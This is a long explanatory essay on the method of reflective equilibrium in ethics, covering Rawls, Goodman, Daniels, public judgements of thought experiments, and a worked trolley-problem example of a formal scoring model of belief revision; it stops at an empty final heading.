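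Her remedy is to use the public's judgements about cases. Scientists often have independent coders classify their observations without knowing what the experiment is meant to show, and the public would do the same job for thought experiments. She borrows this comparison from Christopher Hitchcock. People without philosophical training may have hunches about why it is wrong to break promises, but few are defending a theory of promising.

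Baderin would not ask the public for principles, or for help in reconciling principles with judgements. Linguists, she points out, ask ordinary speakers whether a sentence is grammatical and do not expect them to state the rules of grammar. She also cites a study by Christopher Freiman and Shaun Nichols, in which people rejected the principle that anyone can deserve extra rewards for lucky talents, yet tended to say in concrete cases that the more talented person did deserve more. This inconsistency would be a problem for anyone trying to build a theory out of public opinion, but Baderin finds it encouraging because it suggests that people did not derive their judgements about the cases from the principle.

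Philosophers might object that untrained judges are careless. They may confuse whether someone is morally responsible with whether it would be right to punish him, or may doubt that the heavy man would really stop the trolley. Baderin answers that researchers can explain the distinctions, test whether participants have understood them and exclude those who cannot accept the stipulated facts. She also doubts that philosophers are experts at judging cases. She argues that expertise requires clear and repeated feedback as well as practice, and that philosophers get little such feedback.

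A more serious objection to asking the public is that the public has values too. Baderin herself cites research in which people's judgements of thought experiments varied with their gender or cultural background, and she says that if judgements depend strongly on social class, we should ask whether self-interest is influencing them. Someone who has never heard of a theory of rights can still have learned as a child the rule that inspired it, and the philosophers who devised the theory may have learned the same rule in the same society. Asking the public therefore avoids judgements derived from the theory, but the public's judgements and the theory may still have the same source.

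Asking more people does not necessarily help. A thousand respondents who got their view of the footbridge from a common upbringing provide much less evidence than a thousand who reached it separately. Baderin quotes Catherine Elgin's argument that a shared conviction has probably withstood more challenges than an idiosyncratic one, because people's experiences diverge. If so, agreement counts for more when the people who agree have led different lives. Cunningham (2014), in *Rawlsian Reflective Equilibrium*, reads Rawls as describing a dialogue among many people and similarly holds that their varied perspectives protect the method from the bad kind of circularity. That protection fails wherever everyone shares the same prejudice.

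The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the difficulty that a philosopher seeking reflective equilibrium cannot revise the public's judgements and can only decide how much weight to give them. Baderin suggests starting from the majority's judgement and trusting it less when the public is more divided. She accepts that a philosopher may sometimes overrule the public, but doubts that one who does so consistently is serious about reflective equilibrium.

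Her proposal is best understood as a way to check whether philosophers derived their judgement of a verdict from the theory they are testing. If philosophers who hold the theory accept its verdict and people who don't know the theory do not, the philosophers have some reason to suspect that they did. If both groups accept the verdict, the philosophers can set that suspicion aside, but they still do not know whether the values the two groups share are correct.

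### The Repugnant Conclusion

A theory's verdicts can trouble its own supporters, as the sheriff case troubled Smart. A famous example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Total utilitarianism is the view that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being. To use invented figures, ten billion people with excellent lives might have 100 units of well-being each, for a total of one trillion units. Two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living might have one unit each, for a total of two trillion. Total utilitarianism implies that the second population is better. The same is true however good the lives in the first population are, provided the second population is large enough.

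Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. It troubles people who don't object to utilitarian thinking, and who may have liked the total view because they care how well people's lives go and think it good that more people have good lives. Many of them judge the second population worse because they are bothered by how little each life in it contains. Parfit searched for a theory of beneficence that would avoid this conclusion without creating equally bad problems elsewhere, and he admitted that he had not found one.

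Their judgement depends on their values, and may even come from the same concern for well-being that drew them to the theory. But it cannot simply be derived from the theory, because it counts against it.

The Bayesian arithmetic suggests that a supporter's rejection of a verdict can be especially informative. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a supporter of the total view is 80% confident of it. She has a 95% chance of accepting the verdict about the two populations if the theory is true, and an 80% chance of accepting it even if the theory is false, because she is biased in its favour. If she accepts the verdict, the ratio is only about 1.2 and her confidence should rise to 83%, so her bias makes her acceptance almost worthless as evidence. If she rejects it, the ratio is 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25, and her confidence should fall to 50% despite her bias.

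Some philosophers, including Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer, accept the Repugnant Conclusion. One argument for accepting it is that nobody can properly imagine trillions of people, so we shouldn't trust our reactions to such numbers. In Bayesian terms, they claim that people would be quite likely to reject the verdict even if it were true. If that chance were 15% instead of 5%, the ratio would be 0.75, and the supporter's confidence would fall only to 75%. The two sides then disagree about how reliable one judgement is, and neither has to claim that the whole test is circular.

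### Protons and burning cats

All these figures depend on the assumption that moral judgements respond to moral truth. The philosopher Gilbert Harman challenged that assumption in *The Nature of Morality* (1977) by comparing moral and scientific observation. Lecture notes from Pomona College describe his two examples. In one, somebody sees a cat being set on fire and sees that this is wrong. In the other, a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, which makes the paths of particles visible, and observes that a proton has passed.

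Harman thought that all observers rely on theories, so he did not object to moral observers doing so. The physicist would see only a streak of vapour if she knew nothing about cloud chambers, and the moral observer likewise relies on beliefs about animals, pain and morality. If relying on a theory were enough to make a test circular, tests in physics would be circular too.

Harman argues that scientific and moral observations differ in what we must suppose to explain them. To explain why the physicist observed a proton, we need to suppose that there was a proton. To explain why somebody thought it wrong to burn the cat, we need only suppose that the cat was burning and that the observer had certain moral views. Whether the act really was wrong seems to make no difference to the explanation. If Harman is right, the observer would have made the same judgement whether or not the act was wrong,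 which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.

Nicholas Sturgeon replied by asking what would have happened if the act had not been wrong. As Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022) explains, Sturgeon thinks that burning the cat is wrong because it is gratuitously cruel. For it not to have been wrong, the children would have had to be doing something else, such as petting the cat, and then nobody would have judged it wrong. Lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009) give two more of his examples. If Hitler had not been morally depraved, he would not have had the traits that led him to order the extermination of the Jews, and we would probably not have judged him depraved. If slavery in the United States had been less bad, it would have involved less suffering, and the movement against it would probably have grown more slowly.

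Sturgeon accepted that some judgements fail this test. A person who hates children, and thinks they must be up to no good whenever they are having fun, would condemn them whatever they were doing to the cat, so the wrongness of the act does not explain his judgement. He resembles the evaluator in the table who applies one theory to every case. But Sturgeon thought that most of our moral judgements do change when the moral facts change, and that we have to investigate to find out which ones do.

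Harman could instead ask whether we would still think the children's act wrong if they had done exactly the same thing but it was not wrong. Sturgeon conceded that we might, because we would then have to be badly mistaken about morality in general. But he argued that physics is in the same position, because a physicist with wildly mistaken theories might take a vapour trail for a sign of a proton when no proton was there. So the argument raises no special problem for ethics, since moral facts pass the test when the question is put the first way, and physical facts also fail it when the question is put Harman's way.

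This is a good reply to general scepticism about morality, but it helps less with the footbridge case. The two evaluators agree on everything that happens but disagree about whether the act, with all its facts held fixed, is wrong. Harman was pressing this kind of question. Although Sturgeon can show that our judgements respond to cruelty and suffering, this does not show that they respond correctly to the difference between pushing a man and throwing a switch.

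Scientists also have a way of settling disputes that moral philosophers seem to lack. Fodor (1984), in *Observation Reconsidered*, points out that the more people disagree about, the harder it is to settle anything by arguing from premises. Observation is different, he says, because people do not infer what they see from what they already believe, so they need not agree on premises first. A judgement about the footbridge may also come without any inference. But two people may reach opposite judgements about the same push and stand by them, although they would usually agree on an instrument reading.

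Some philosophers reject Harman's view that evidence supports only what helps to explain it. *Moral Explanation* (2021) argues that, without this view, moral principles can be tested in the way scientific ones are. A judgement could then support a theory even if no moral fact caused it. But an evaluator would still need some reason to think that she is more likely to make that judgement if the theory is true than if it is false.

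### Defending moral judgement with moral judgement

An evaluator has to use moral judgement to check how often moral judgements have been right in the past, which would be the obvious way to get such a reason. If she listed a hundred confident judgements, about cruelty, slavery and so on, and noted that nearly all were correct, she would have relied on moral judgement to assess each one.

Alston's paper is about the same problem in perception. You form the belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and I check by looking. If I make many such checks and find that 97% of the beliefs were true, I seem to have good evidence that perception is reliable, but I relied on perception every time I checked. A camera would not help, because somebody has to look at the photograph. The argument is epistemically circular, because in accepting the premises I already assume in practice that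 perception is reliable. That conclusion is not one of the premises, so the argument is not logically circular.

Alston argues that this need not ruin the argument. Suppose someone can be justified in believing that a goldfinch is there just because she seems to see one and has no reason for doubt. Then she does not first have to be justified in believing that perception is reliable, so she can justifiably accept each premise and infer the conclusion. He says that requiring a prior justification for trusting perception would start a regress, since whatever justified that trust would need its own justification. But he admits that the argument cannot persuade anyone who really doubts perception, because they will not accept the premises.

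If Alston is right, epistemic circularity does not by itself discredit moral judgement. Someone could be justified in thinking that cruelty is wrong without first showing that moral judgement is reliable. But Alston's list of basic sources contains perception, memory, introspection and reasoning, and adding moral judgement to it would require a separate argument.

Alston's tolerance of circular arguments has an unwelcome consequence, which he later acknowledged. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes him as saying that if crystal-ball gazing is reliable, we can show by its track record that it is reliable. The same article describes Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, who trusts her car's fuel gauge without knowing whether it works. Each time it reads "full", she concludes both that it reads "full" and that the tank is full. After many readings, she infers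 that the gauge is always right. Most people think she has learned nothing about the gauge. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* also argues that Alston's view has worse consequences than he thought.

Roxanne's check is worthless because the gauge could not have failed it. She never compares its readings with anything else, such as the amount of petrol it takes to fill the tank. Some circular checks are better because they can give an unfavourable result. When I look for the goldfinch, I may not see it, so perception can give results that count against its own reliability. Similarly, a supporter of the total view who recoils from the Repugnant Conclusion has found a conflict between two of her own moral judgements, at least one of which must be wrong.

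But the order effects and the disagreement about the footbridge suggest that moral judgement does worse than perception on checks of this kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the view that circular arguments cannot restore our trust in a source once we have a positive reason to think it unreliable. On that view, an evaluator who knows about the order effects cannot set them aside by pointing out that her judgements about the switch and the footbridge fit her other moral judgements. She needs to find out which of her judgements stay the same when the order of the cases changes, and she can do that without assuming that any of them are true.

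## How reflective equilibrium works, step by step

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the method before it had a name, applying it to logic rather than ethics. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he held that a rule of deduction is justified if it agrees with the particular inferences we accept, and that an inference is justified if it follows an accepted rule. He admitted that this looks circular but called the circle "virtuous".

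Goodman argued that rules of inference and particular inferences can correct each other. Suppose a man argues that if it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained. His rule seems to be that "if A then B", together with B, proves A. But the same rule would prove that Rex the dog is a cat, since if Rex is a cat he is an animal, and he is an animal. The man won't accept that, so he gives up the rule, and then has to admit that the wet street doesn't prove it rained. Goodman thought that we amend a rule when it yields an inference we are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference when it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. In his view, once the rules and inferences agree, neither needs further justification.

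The utilitarian who derives his verdict on the transplant case from his theory can never find the two in disagreement, as the man with the wet street did. But Goodman's account relies on what the reasoner is unwilling to give up. This causes little trouble in logic, since most people are unwilling to call a dog a cat, but in ethics people differ in what they are unwilling to give up.

Brun (2013) points out in *Reflective Equilibrium Without Intuitions?* that Goodman was describing how rules are justified, not how people actually arrive at them. To justify a set of rules, we only have to show how someone could have developed it from the inferences they accepted at the start.

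### Rawls in 1951, 1971 and 1974

Rawls published a first version of the method for ethics in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* in 1951. It began with "competent moral judges", people of at least normal intelligence who know the ordinary facts of life, look for reasons on both sides, try to allow for their own biases and can imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. Rawls did not define these judges by their moral opinions, because he wanted to count a principle as better supported if competent judges seem to apply it intuitively. Their agreement would not support the principle if he had chosen them because they applied it.

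He then set seven tests for the judges' verdicts, some stricter than any philosophers now use. The case had to involve a real conflict of interests, which rules out invented cases such as the footbridge. The verdict also had to match those that competent judges had reached on similar cases at other times and places.

Rawls hoped to find an "explication" of the verdicts that passed, a set of principles that any competent person could apply to the same cases with the same results. The principles mostly had to fit the verdicts, but he allowed exceptions. For example, people often blame someone for a trait he could not have changed even if he had chosen to. When reminded of the rule that nobody deserves blame for such traits, many decide that the rule is right and their judgement was wrong. Rawls counted it in favour of a principle if it could lead people to give up judgements that conflicted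 with it.

Twenty years later, this two-way correction had become central to *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999, first published in 1971). Rawls wanted to describe the "original position", an imagined situation in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own wealth or social position. He proposed to start from conditions that most people would accept, see which principles followed, and compare these with firm convictions, such as the conviction that racial discrimination is unjust. He called these convictions "provisional fixed points". If the principles and convictions clashed, he could change either the conditions or the convictions. He named the result reflective equilibrium. It is an equilibrium because principles and judgements coincide, and reflective because we know which principles our judgements conform to and what premises the principles come from.

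Rawls had also dropped the panel of judges, writing that only the views of the reader and the author counted for the purposes of the book. Under his 1951 test, a verdict was not a considered judgement if competent people disagreed about it. Without that test, the two evaluators who disagree about the footbridge can each use their own verdict.

In *The Independence of Moral Theory* (1974), as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls said explicitly that considered judgements could have any level of generality, whereas in 1951 he had defined them as judgements on cases. He also described the inquiry as "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose objective moral truths. In 1951 he had hoped to show that moral rules can be objective in much the way scientific knowledge is.

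### What goes in

Suppose that Ruth, a retired teacher, wants to know when people must keep their promises. She writes down five things she thinks:

- Her brother was wrong to go fishing on the day he had promised to help a neighbour move house.
- A driver may miss a lunch he promised to have with a friend if he has to take an injured cyclist to hospital.
- A daughter who promised her dying father to keep his piano would be wrong to sell it, although he will never know.
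- Ruth's cousin is wrong to refuse her a loan that he promised her.
- If breaking a promise hurts nobody, there is nothing wrong with it. (Ruth is not sure about this one.)

The last item looks like a principle, but it is on the list because Ruth is inclined to believe it. According to Brun, a sentence is a judgement if a person is committed to it, however weakly, and a principle if it is part of a proposed system, so the same sentence can be both.

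Ruth then filters her judgements. She stands to gain from her cousin's loan, so she crosses out her judgement about it. The piano case is harder. Her father died last month and the case upsets her, so Rawls's conditions give her a reason to set aside her judgement about it. But she may believe that grief makes people notice what they owe the dead, and that she would judge worse if she were calm. Whether she treats her grief as a distortion depends partly on what she already values, so her values affect the result before she considers any principles.

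They also affect it through her confidence. Rawls would let her discard the judgement she is unsure about, and then nothing on her list would count against keeping promises to the dead. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* (2006), objects to discarding hesitant judgements in advance. He imagines one principle that matches ten out of ten hesitant judgements, and a rival that matches only one judgement, of which he is completely certain. If he keeps only the confident judgement, the rival wins, although the first principle may well capture his views better. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a person with far-right commitments who has some egalitarian and liberal judgements but little confidence in them. Filtering by confidence would remove those judgements before he could find any principle to support them.

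Knight's objection seems right, but confidence still matters even if Ruth keeps her hesitant judgements. She will change her mind more easily about the judgements she is less sure of, and how sure she is may depend on how she was brought up.

Other philosophers want a stricter filter that excludes any unjustified judgement, because someone can be calm, informed and disinterested and still confidently believe something monstrous. Most defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that we cannot tell which judgements are unjustified until we have considered the relevant theories. The philosopher Catherine Elgin uses no filter. She admits every initial commitment and expects the process itself to weed out the bad ones, as Baumberger and Brun explain in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding* (2021).

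### Proposing a principle and revising it

Suppose Ruth keeps all her judgements except the one about the loan. She first tries the principle that people must keep a promise unless breaking it would prevent a serious harm. This fits her judgements about the neighbour, the cyclist and the piano. A rival principle is that breaking a promise is wrong only when it causes more harm than keeping it would. The rival fits the neighbour, the cyclist and her hesitant general judgement, but it implies that the daughter may sell the piano if the sale harms nobody. Ruth can try out either principle without believing it. She could avoid all conflict by writing a separate rule for each case, but Rawls saw in 1951 that she would gain nothing by doing so.

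Verdicts depend on facts as well as principles, so a change in factual beliefs can also make a principle conflict with a judgement. According to Brun, Betz and Beisbart's (2025) introduction to the collection *Reflective equilibrium*, the philosopher Manuel Cordes has studied this dependence using the principle in British law that nobody should be tried twice for the same crime. DNA testing changed what people believed a second trial could establish, and the principle came to conflict with their judgements about particular cases.

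Ruth prefers her first principle and tests it on a new case. A widow promised her late husband never to sell their house, and now she wants to live near her grandchildren. Staying would not do her serious harm, so the principle implies that she must stay. Ruth thinks it is permissible for the widow to move.

Ruth could change her mind about the widow, switch to the rival principle or amend her own. She decides to amend hers so that people must keep a promise unless keeping it would burden somebody far more than the person who received the promise could reasonably have asked. This exception covers leaving a cyclist without treatment, but not missing a day's fishing. The daughter must keep the piano, since it only takes up the corner of a room, but the widow may move.

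This leaves the hesitant judgement that harmless promise-breaking is never wrong, which conflicts with the piano case. Ruth drops it and explains that she had been thinking of trivial promises that nobody cares about. Brun requires such an explanation whenever someone gives up an initial commitment. In his example, a man defends gay marriage on the principle that consenting adults may do as they choose, then finds that he can no longer condemn polygamy. The man might explain that he never felt strongly about polygamy, or that his view of it was a cultural prejudice.

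But the method didn't require Ruth to give up that judgement. Someone with the same five judgements who felt surer that only harm matters could have kept the rival principle and concluded that the daughter may sell the piano. So the choice of what to give up also depends on the evaluator's values. The order in which the evaluator deals with the conflicts may matter too, and some philosophers have studied this with computer models.

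Ruth also uses her values, less obviously, when she applies her amendment. She has to decide what a dying father can "reasonably" ask, and she will probably decide in a way that fits what she already thinks about pianos and houses. A vague principle is easy to fit to her judgments, so she learns very little when they agree.

### When the process stops

Ruth can stop when her principle and her judgements agree, though perhaps not permanently. Rawls warned that a new case, or a closer look at the premises, can upset the equilibrium.

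Baumberger and Brun require more than agreement. The theory must also serve the goals of the inquiry, which may include simplicity, precision and wide scope. Without such goals, they argue, Ruth would have no reason to move beyond her initial list. She must also respect the commitments she started with, and any she formed along the way, by being able to explain every change. If she ended up with a theory on which hurting people for fun was acceptable, they would say she had changed the subject and no longer had a theory of morality. Finally, some of her resulting commitments must have some credibility that does not come from fitting the others.

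The second and third requirements are in tension. Ruth's goals give her reason to change her judgements for the sake of a better theory, while her initial judgements give her reason not to. She again has to decide how much simplicity is worth giving up one judgement about a piano.

### Narrow and wide equilibrium

In a narrow reflective equilibrium, a person fits principles to the judgements she already has and makes only minor corrections. Ruth has done little more than this. In a wide reflective equilibrium, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and her other beliefs that bear on the question. Ideally she would consider every plausible principle and every relevant argument, but Rawls doubted that anyone could.

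In 1979, Norman Daniels gave the standard account of the difference between narrow and wide reflective equilibrium. He distinguished three sets of beliefs: (a) considered moral judgements, (b) moral principles and (c) relevant background theories, for instance about what a person is or what role morality has in society. Narrow equilibrium is agreement between (a) and (b), while wide equilibrium also requires agreement with (c).

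For Ruth, the relevant background theories concern death and the purpose of promising. If she becomes convinced that promises protect the interests of the people who receive them, and that a person's interests end at death, she will have to reconsider her judgement about the piano. Or she may come to think that promising exists so that people can rely on each other, and that the dying need this more than most because they cannot check whether we keep our word. That theory would support her judgement.

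Background theories can show the evaluator that she was wrong even where her principles and judgements agree. This is the main advantage of wide reflective equilibrium, and she loses it if she chooses her background theories to suit her verdicts.

### The independence constraint

Suppose Ruth's only reason for saying that the dead have interests is that it would be wrong to sell the piano. She cannot then cite those interests as further support for a principle that the piano case already supports.

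The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a more elaborate example. Someone is convinced that no one should be very badly off, and this judgement supports a sufficiency principle that requires the same thing. The person then claims that two background theories together also support the principle. The first, luck egalitarianism, holds that no one should be badly off except through their own genuine choice. That theory alone would allow a gambler who has lost everything to remain very badly off. The second, hard determinism, removes this exception because it implies that no one is responsible for their choices.

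But when asked why he accepts hard determinism, the person answers that no one should be very badly off. He has used that judgement twice, to support the principle directly and to support a theory that the argument needs. If he gave up the judgement, the principle would lose both supports.

Daniels's independence constraint is meant to exclude such cases. It requires the background theories to show that the principles are better than their rivals for reasons "to some degree independent" of how well the principles fit the considered judgements. Otherwise the wide equilibrium gives the principles no more support than the narrow one. In practice, a judgement that directly supports the principles must not also support the background theories.

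D. W. Haslett objected in 1987 that anyone could satisfy the constraint artificially. Ruth could leave some of her judgements out of the narrow equilibrium and use them to support the background theories instead, so that this support would look independent. Knight replies that the constraint does not allow this. If a judgement supports the principles, it counts as support for them whether or not Ruth includes it in the narrow equilibrium, and the background theory needs other support.

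This answers Haslett as long as we can tell which judgements support what. But the constraint does not rule out shared sources. Ruth's judgement about the piano and her belief that the dead have interests could satisfy it even if both came from the same religious upbringing.

Michael DePaul objected in 1993 that the constraint is unnecessary, because a person who invents background beliefs to suit her moral judgements is not following the method. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that deliberate circularity may not be the main problem. Daniels also worried that a principle might match our judgements by accident, as a scientific generalization can match the observations so far without being a law. Scientists guard against this by asking whether the generalization fits connected theories, and Daniels wanted to do the same in ethics. DePaul thought considering more cases would be enough.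 More cases would help if the match were a coincidence, but less so if the same bias affected Ruth's judgement of every case, so it makes sense to use both checks, as Margaret Holmgren proposed.

### How far a person may change her mind

Philosophers also disagree about how much weight initial judgements should keep. Elgin holds that a person should keep an initial judgement unless there is a reason to drop it. She argues that without this tie to something outside the theory, beliefs could support each other merely because the person had ignored everything that counted against them.

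DePaul defended a radical version, in which initial judgements have no such priority. He contrasted it with a conservative version that only removes inconsistencies, guided by how strongly the person held each belief at the start. In the conservative version, he said, anyone who could reason, or "perhaps a machine", could do the rest once the initial judgements were in place. He objected that the conservative version assumes we know as much about morality at the start of an inquiry as we ever will. In the radical version, a person may undergo something like a conversion, as some readers of Marx or Nietzsche have.

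Elgin and DePaul disagree less than these descriptions suggest. Elgin accepts that new considerations can dislodge initial commitments, and Rawls said that a person's sense of justice "may or may not undergo a radical shift". They still disagree about who has the burden of proof. If Ruth has no reason either way about the piano, Elgin would let her keep her initial judgement, whereas the radical version gives no weight to her having held it first.

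DePaul also argued that experiences other than philosophical arguments can legitimately change a person's moral views. Knight agrees, and suggests that a white middle-class man might correct for his limited experience by watching a film about the lives of black working-class women. Ruth might volunteer in a hospice and find that the dying care much less about pianos than she had thought.

Knight thinks people should seek out any experiences that might offset their biases, except those that would corrupt them. But people disagree about which experiences are corrupting. A devout parent and a secular teacher may sincerely give opposite answers. The radical version gives Ruth more ways to escape her initial values, but she will use some of those values to decide which experiences to seek.

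### What supports what

If every belief needs support from another belief, it seems justification can never begin. Foundationalists reply that some beliefs are justified without support from others. Coherentists reply that beliefs can justify one another by fitting together. Most philosophers take reflective equilibrium to be a coherentist method, and Rawls encouraged this reading by writing that justification is a matter of "everything fitting together into one coherent view".

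Knight thinks this reading is incomplete. He imagines two sets of judgements, principles and background theories. Each set is perfectly coherent, but the two contradict each other. A person who completes the process accepts the first. Coherence cannot explain why she is justified in preferring it, because the second is just as coherent. The only difference is that she believes the first. Knight concludes that considered judgements provide some justification of their own, even though a person may revise any of them, and that the method is partly foundationalist.

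Brun reaches a similar position by a different argument. He thinks coherence can strengthen beliefs that already have some credibility but cannot create credibility from nothing, since a good novel is also coherent. If so, some of Ruth's judgements need initial credibility, meaning some reason to think them true before she starts looking for coherence. Baumberger and Brun add that a judgement can also gain credibility later, for instance from new evidence, or lose the credibility it had at the start.

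According to both arguments, the evaluator's own judgements are indispensable. Knight's example also shows that these judgements can decide the outcome, because someone else could have followed the same procedure and ended with the other package. The most disputed question about the method is whether believing something is any reason to think it true.

### Two recent versions

Because philosophers describe the method in many ways, Michael W. Schmidt has proposed a minimal definition with four conditions, which Brun, Betz and Beisbart summarize. A person must start from her current beliefs and the theories she thinks relevant, be prepared to revise any belief, consider as wide a range of beliefs as possible and assess them as a whole, and identify the most plausible system that her time and resources allow. The definition does not restrict the input to considered judgements. Schmidt thinks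 such a filter may be justified for particular purposes, but that one should use the minimal method to justify it. Ruth would then have to defend her decision to discount her grief the same way she defends her view of promises.

Wibren van der Burg's version is designed specifically for moral philosophy. He thinks Rawls combined two traditions that do not fit together, pragmatism and Kant's philosophy, and he removes the Kantian parts. The resulting method has three connected aims: right action, moral understanding and self-improvement. He would not restrict the input to confident convictions or exclude comprehensive views, such as a religion or a whole philosophy of life. Ruth could therefore include her religious beliefs about the dead, provided she confronts them with other philosophical perspectives.

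Van der Burg does not mind that nobody can show the method leads to truth or certainty, because he expects our views to remain mistaken in many ways whatever method we use. On his account, Ruth can call the exercise a success if she acts better and understands promises better afterwards. But she can't tell whether it has worked without already having some view of what acting better means.

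## A formal model and how far its results depend on the starting point

Ruth had to decide how much she valued a simpler principle and how closely to stick to her first judgements, and the method gave her no rule for either decision. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) represents these decisions as numbers in a formal model. A computer can run the model, so researchers can start it from thousands of different sets of judgements and compare the results.

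### Sentences, arguments and commitments

The model begins with a sentence pool, which is a fixed list of sentences relevant to some topic, together with their negations. A fixed set of valid arguments records which sentences follow from which. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives a small example with four sentences, which he took from Tanja Rechnitzer's reconstruction of Thomson's 2008 article on the trolley problem:

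- s1: A judge must not have an innocent person framed and executed to save five hostages.
- s2: The bystander at the switch may divert the trolley towards the one workman.
- s3: The bystander on the bridge must not push the heavy man.
- s4: Nobody may save five people if this requires killing someone else.

The general principle s4 implies s1 and s3. It also implies that s2 is false, so anyone who accepts s2 must reject s4.

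The simulated reasoner, or agent, has a set of commitments (C), the sentences she accepts. Those she starts with are her initial commitments (C0). She never accepts a sentence together with its negation, but her commitments may contradict each other less obviously, as s2 and s4 do. She also has a theory (T), a consistent set of sentences that serve as her principles. Any sentence in the pool can be a principle, even a verdict on a single case. The content of a theory is everything that follows from its principles, including the principles themselves.

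This is a model of narrow reflective equilibrium. Beisbart and colleagues suggest that it could include background theories by also counting arguments that are valid only if those theories are true.

### Scoring a state and improving it

An achievement function gives every combination of commitments and theory a score:

Z(C, T | C0) = aA · A(C, T) + aS · S(T) + aF · F(C | C0)

A stands for account, S for systematicity and F for faithfulness. Each measure equals 1 − x², where x is the amount of failure. The weights aA, aS and aF add up to 1 and set how much each measure counts.

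Account measures how well the theory fits the commitments. The agent gets a penalty of 1 for each commitment the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each sentence the theory implies but she has no view on. Dividing the sum of the penalties by the number of sentences in the pool (not counting negations) gives x.

Theories score higher on systematicity when they imply a lot from few principles. Here x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences in the theory's content. A theory with one principle therefore scores 1, however little it implies, and a theory with no principles scores 0.

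Faithfulness measures how much of the agent's starting point she has kept. She gets a penalty of 1 for each initial commitment she has dropped or reversed, and no penalty for new commitments. As before, x is the total penalty divided by the size of the pool.

Because the model squares x, each additional failure counts more than the one before. In a pool of four sentences, the first initial commitment she gives up lowers her faithfulness by 1/16, and the second lowers it by another 3/16.

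The agent then improves her position by alternating between two steps. She first holds her commitments fixed and adopts the theory that gives the highest Z, then holds that theory fixed and adopts the commitments that give the highest Z. If several options tie, she keeps her current one if it is among them and otherwise picks one at random. She stops when neither step changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues prove that her score never falls and that she always reaches a stopping point, called a fixed point.

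A fixed point need not have the highest possible score, because the agent adjusts her theory and her commitments one at a time. Beisbart and colleagues call the ideal result a "full RE state"; this section calls it full equilibrium. An agent is in full equilibrium if, given her initial commitments, no other combination of theory and commitments would score higher, and if her commitments are exactly the content of her theory.

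### The trolley example by hand

Freivogel's agent starts with s1, s2 and s3, the judgements most people make about the three cases. Freivogel sets the weights at 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

She first looks for a theory. If she adopts s4 as her only principle, it contradicts s2 (a penalty of 1) and commits her to s4, on which she had no view (a penalty of 0.3). So x is 1.3 ÷ 4 = 0.325, and account is 1 − 0.325², or about 0.894. Systematicity and faithfulness are both 1, and Z is 0.942. She could instead use her three judgements as principles. Account would then be 0.994, since the only penalty is for the implied rejection of s4. But with three principles and four sentences of content, systematicity would be 1 − (2 ÷ 4)² = 0.75, and Z would be only 0.909. No other theory has a higher Z than s4, so she adopts it.

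She then revises her commitments. If she accepts everything that s4 implies, account rises to 1. She has reversed one initial judgement out of a pool of four sentences, so faithfulness is 1 − (1 ÷ 4)² = 0.9375. The total is:

Z = 0.55 × 1 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.9375 = 0.99375

Neither step can improve on this, so she stops in full equilibrium. She now believes that the bystander may not divert the trolley, the view Thomson had reached by 2008.

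The table compares this result with two others that keep the judgement about the switch, and shows how each would score under different weights. In every row the agent's commitments match the content of her theory exactly, so the score for account is 1. Freivogel reports the first result, and the other scores follow from the formula.

| Principles in the final theory | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z at 0.55 / 0.35 / 0.10 | Z at 0.46 / 0.10 / 0.44 | Z at 0.55 / 0.20 / 0.25 |
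|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s4 (she may not divert the trolley) | 1 | 0.9375 | 0.994 | 0.973 | 0.984 |
| s1, s2 and s3 (she keeps all her judgements) | 0.75 | 1 | 0.913 | 0.975 | 0.950 |
| s2 alone (she has no view on the judge or the bridge) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.975 | 0.890 | 0.938 |

With Freivogel's weights, the agent incurs a penalty of 0.0875 if she keeps all three judgements, because she then needs two extra principles. Reversing her judgement about the switch carries a penalty of only 0.00625, one fourteenth as large, so she reverses it. The only information about trolleys, rights or killing in the calculation is the three arguments that link s4 to the cases.

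### Different weights and a different starting point

Freivogel also used the weights 0.46, 0.10 and 0.44 to check whether his general findings were robust. With these weights the agent keeps all three judgements and diverts the trolley. This result beats the earlier one whenever faithfulness weighs more than four times as much as systematicity.

Under the third set of weights, also one of Freivogel's, reversing the judgement about the switch would give her the highest score, 0.984, but the alternating steps never lead her to do so. In the first step she adopts the three-principle theory, because it scores 0.947 and s4 scores 0.942. She eventually stops at 0.950, where she could raise her score only by changing her theory and her commitments at the same time.

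Under the original weights, the agent might instead begin with the same three judgements but also reject s4, perhaps because she has noticed that it conflicts with her view of the switch. The best-fitting theory in the first step is then s2 plus one of the other two judgements, chosen at random, and she drops the judgement it leaves out. In the next round she simplifies the theory again, to s2 alone, and drops the other judgement as well. She ends with a score of 0.975, believing that the bystander may divert the trolley and that s4 is false, and with no view on whether a judge may frame an innocent person.

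Few people would consider this an improvement. It happens because the model counts a single verdict as a perfectly systematic theory. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean 2024) acknowledges that the original measure of systematicity has shortcomings, discusses alternatives, and examines how often the model produces "trivial" outcomes that consist of one commitment and one principle.

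The result also depends on which sentences are in the pool. Suppose we add a fifth, a version of Thomson's earlier theory of rights that implies s1, s2 and s3. An agent who starts with those three judgements can then explain them all with this one principle and reach a perfect score of 1 without giving any of them up. The first agent gave up her judgement about the switch partly because the pool contained no better principle.

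### Thousands of starting points

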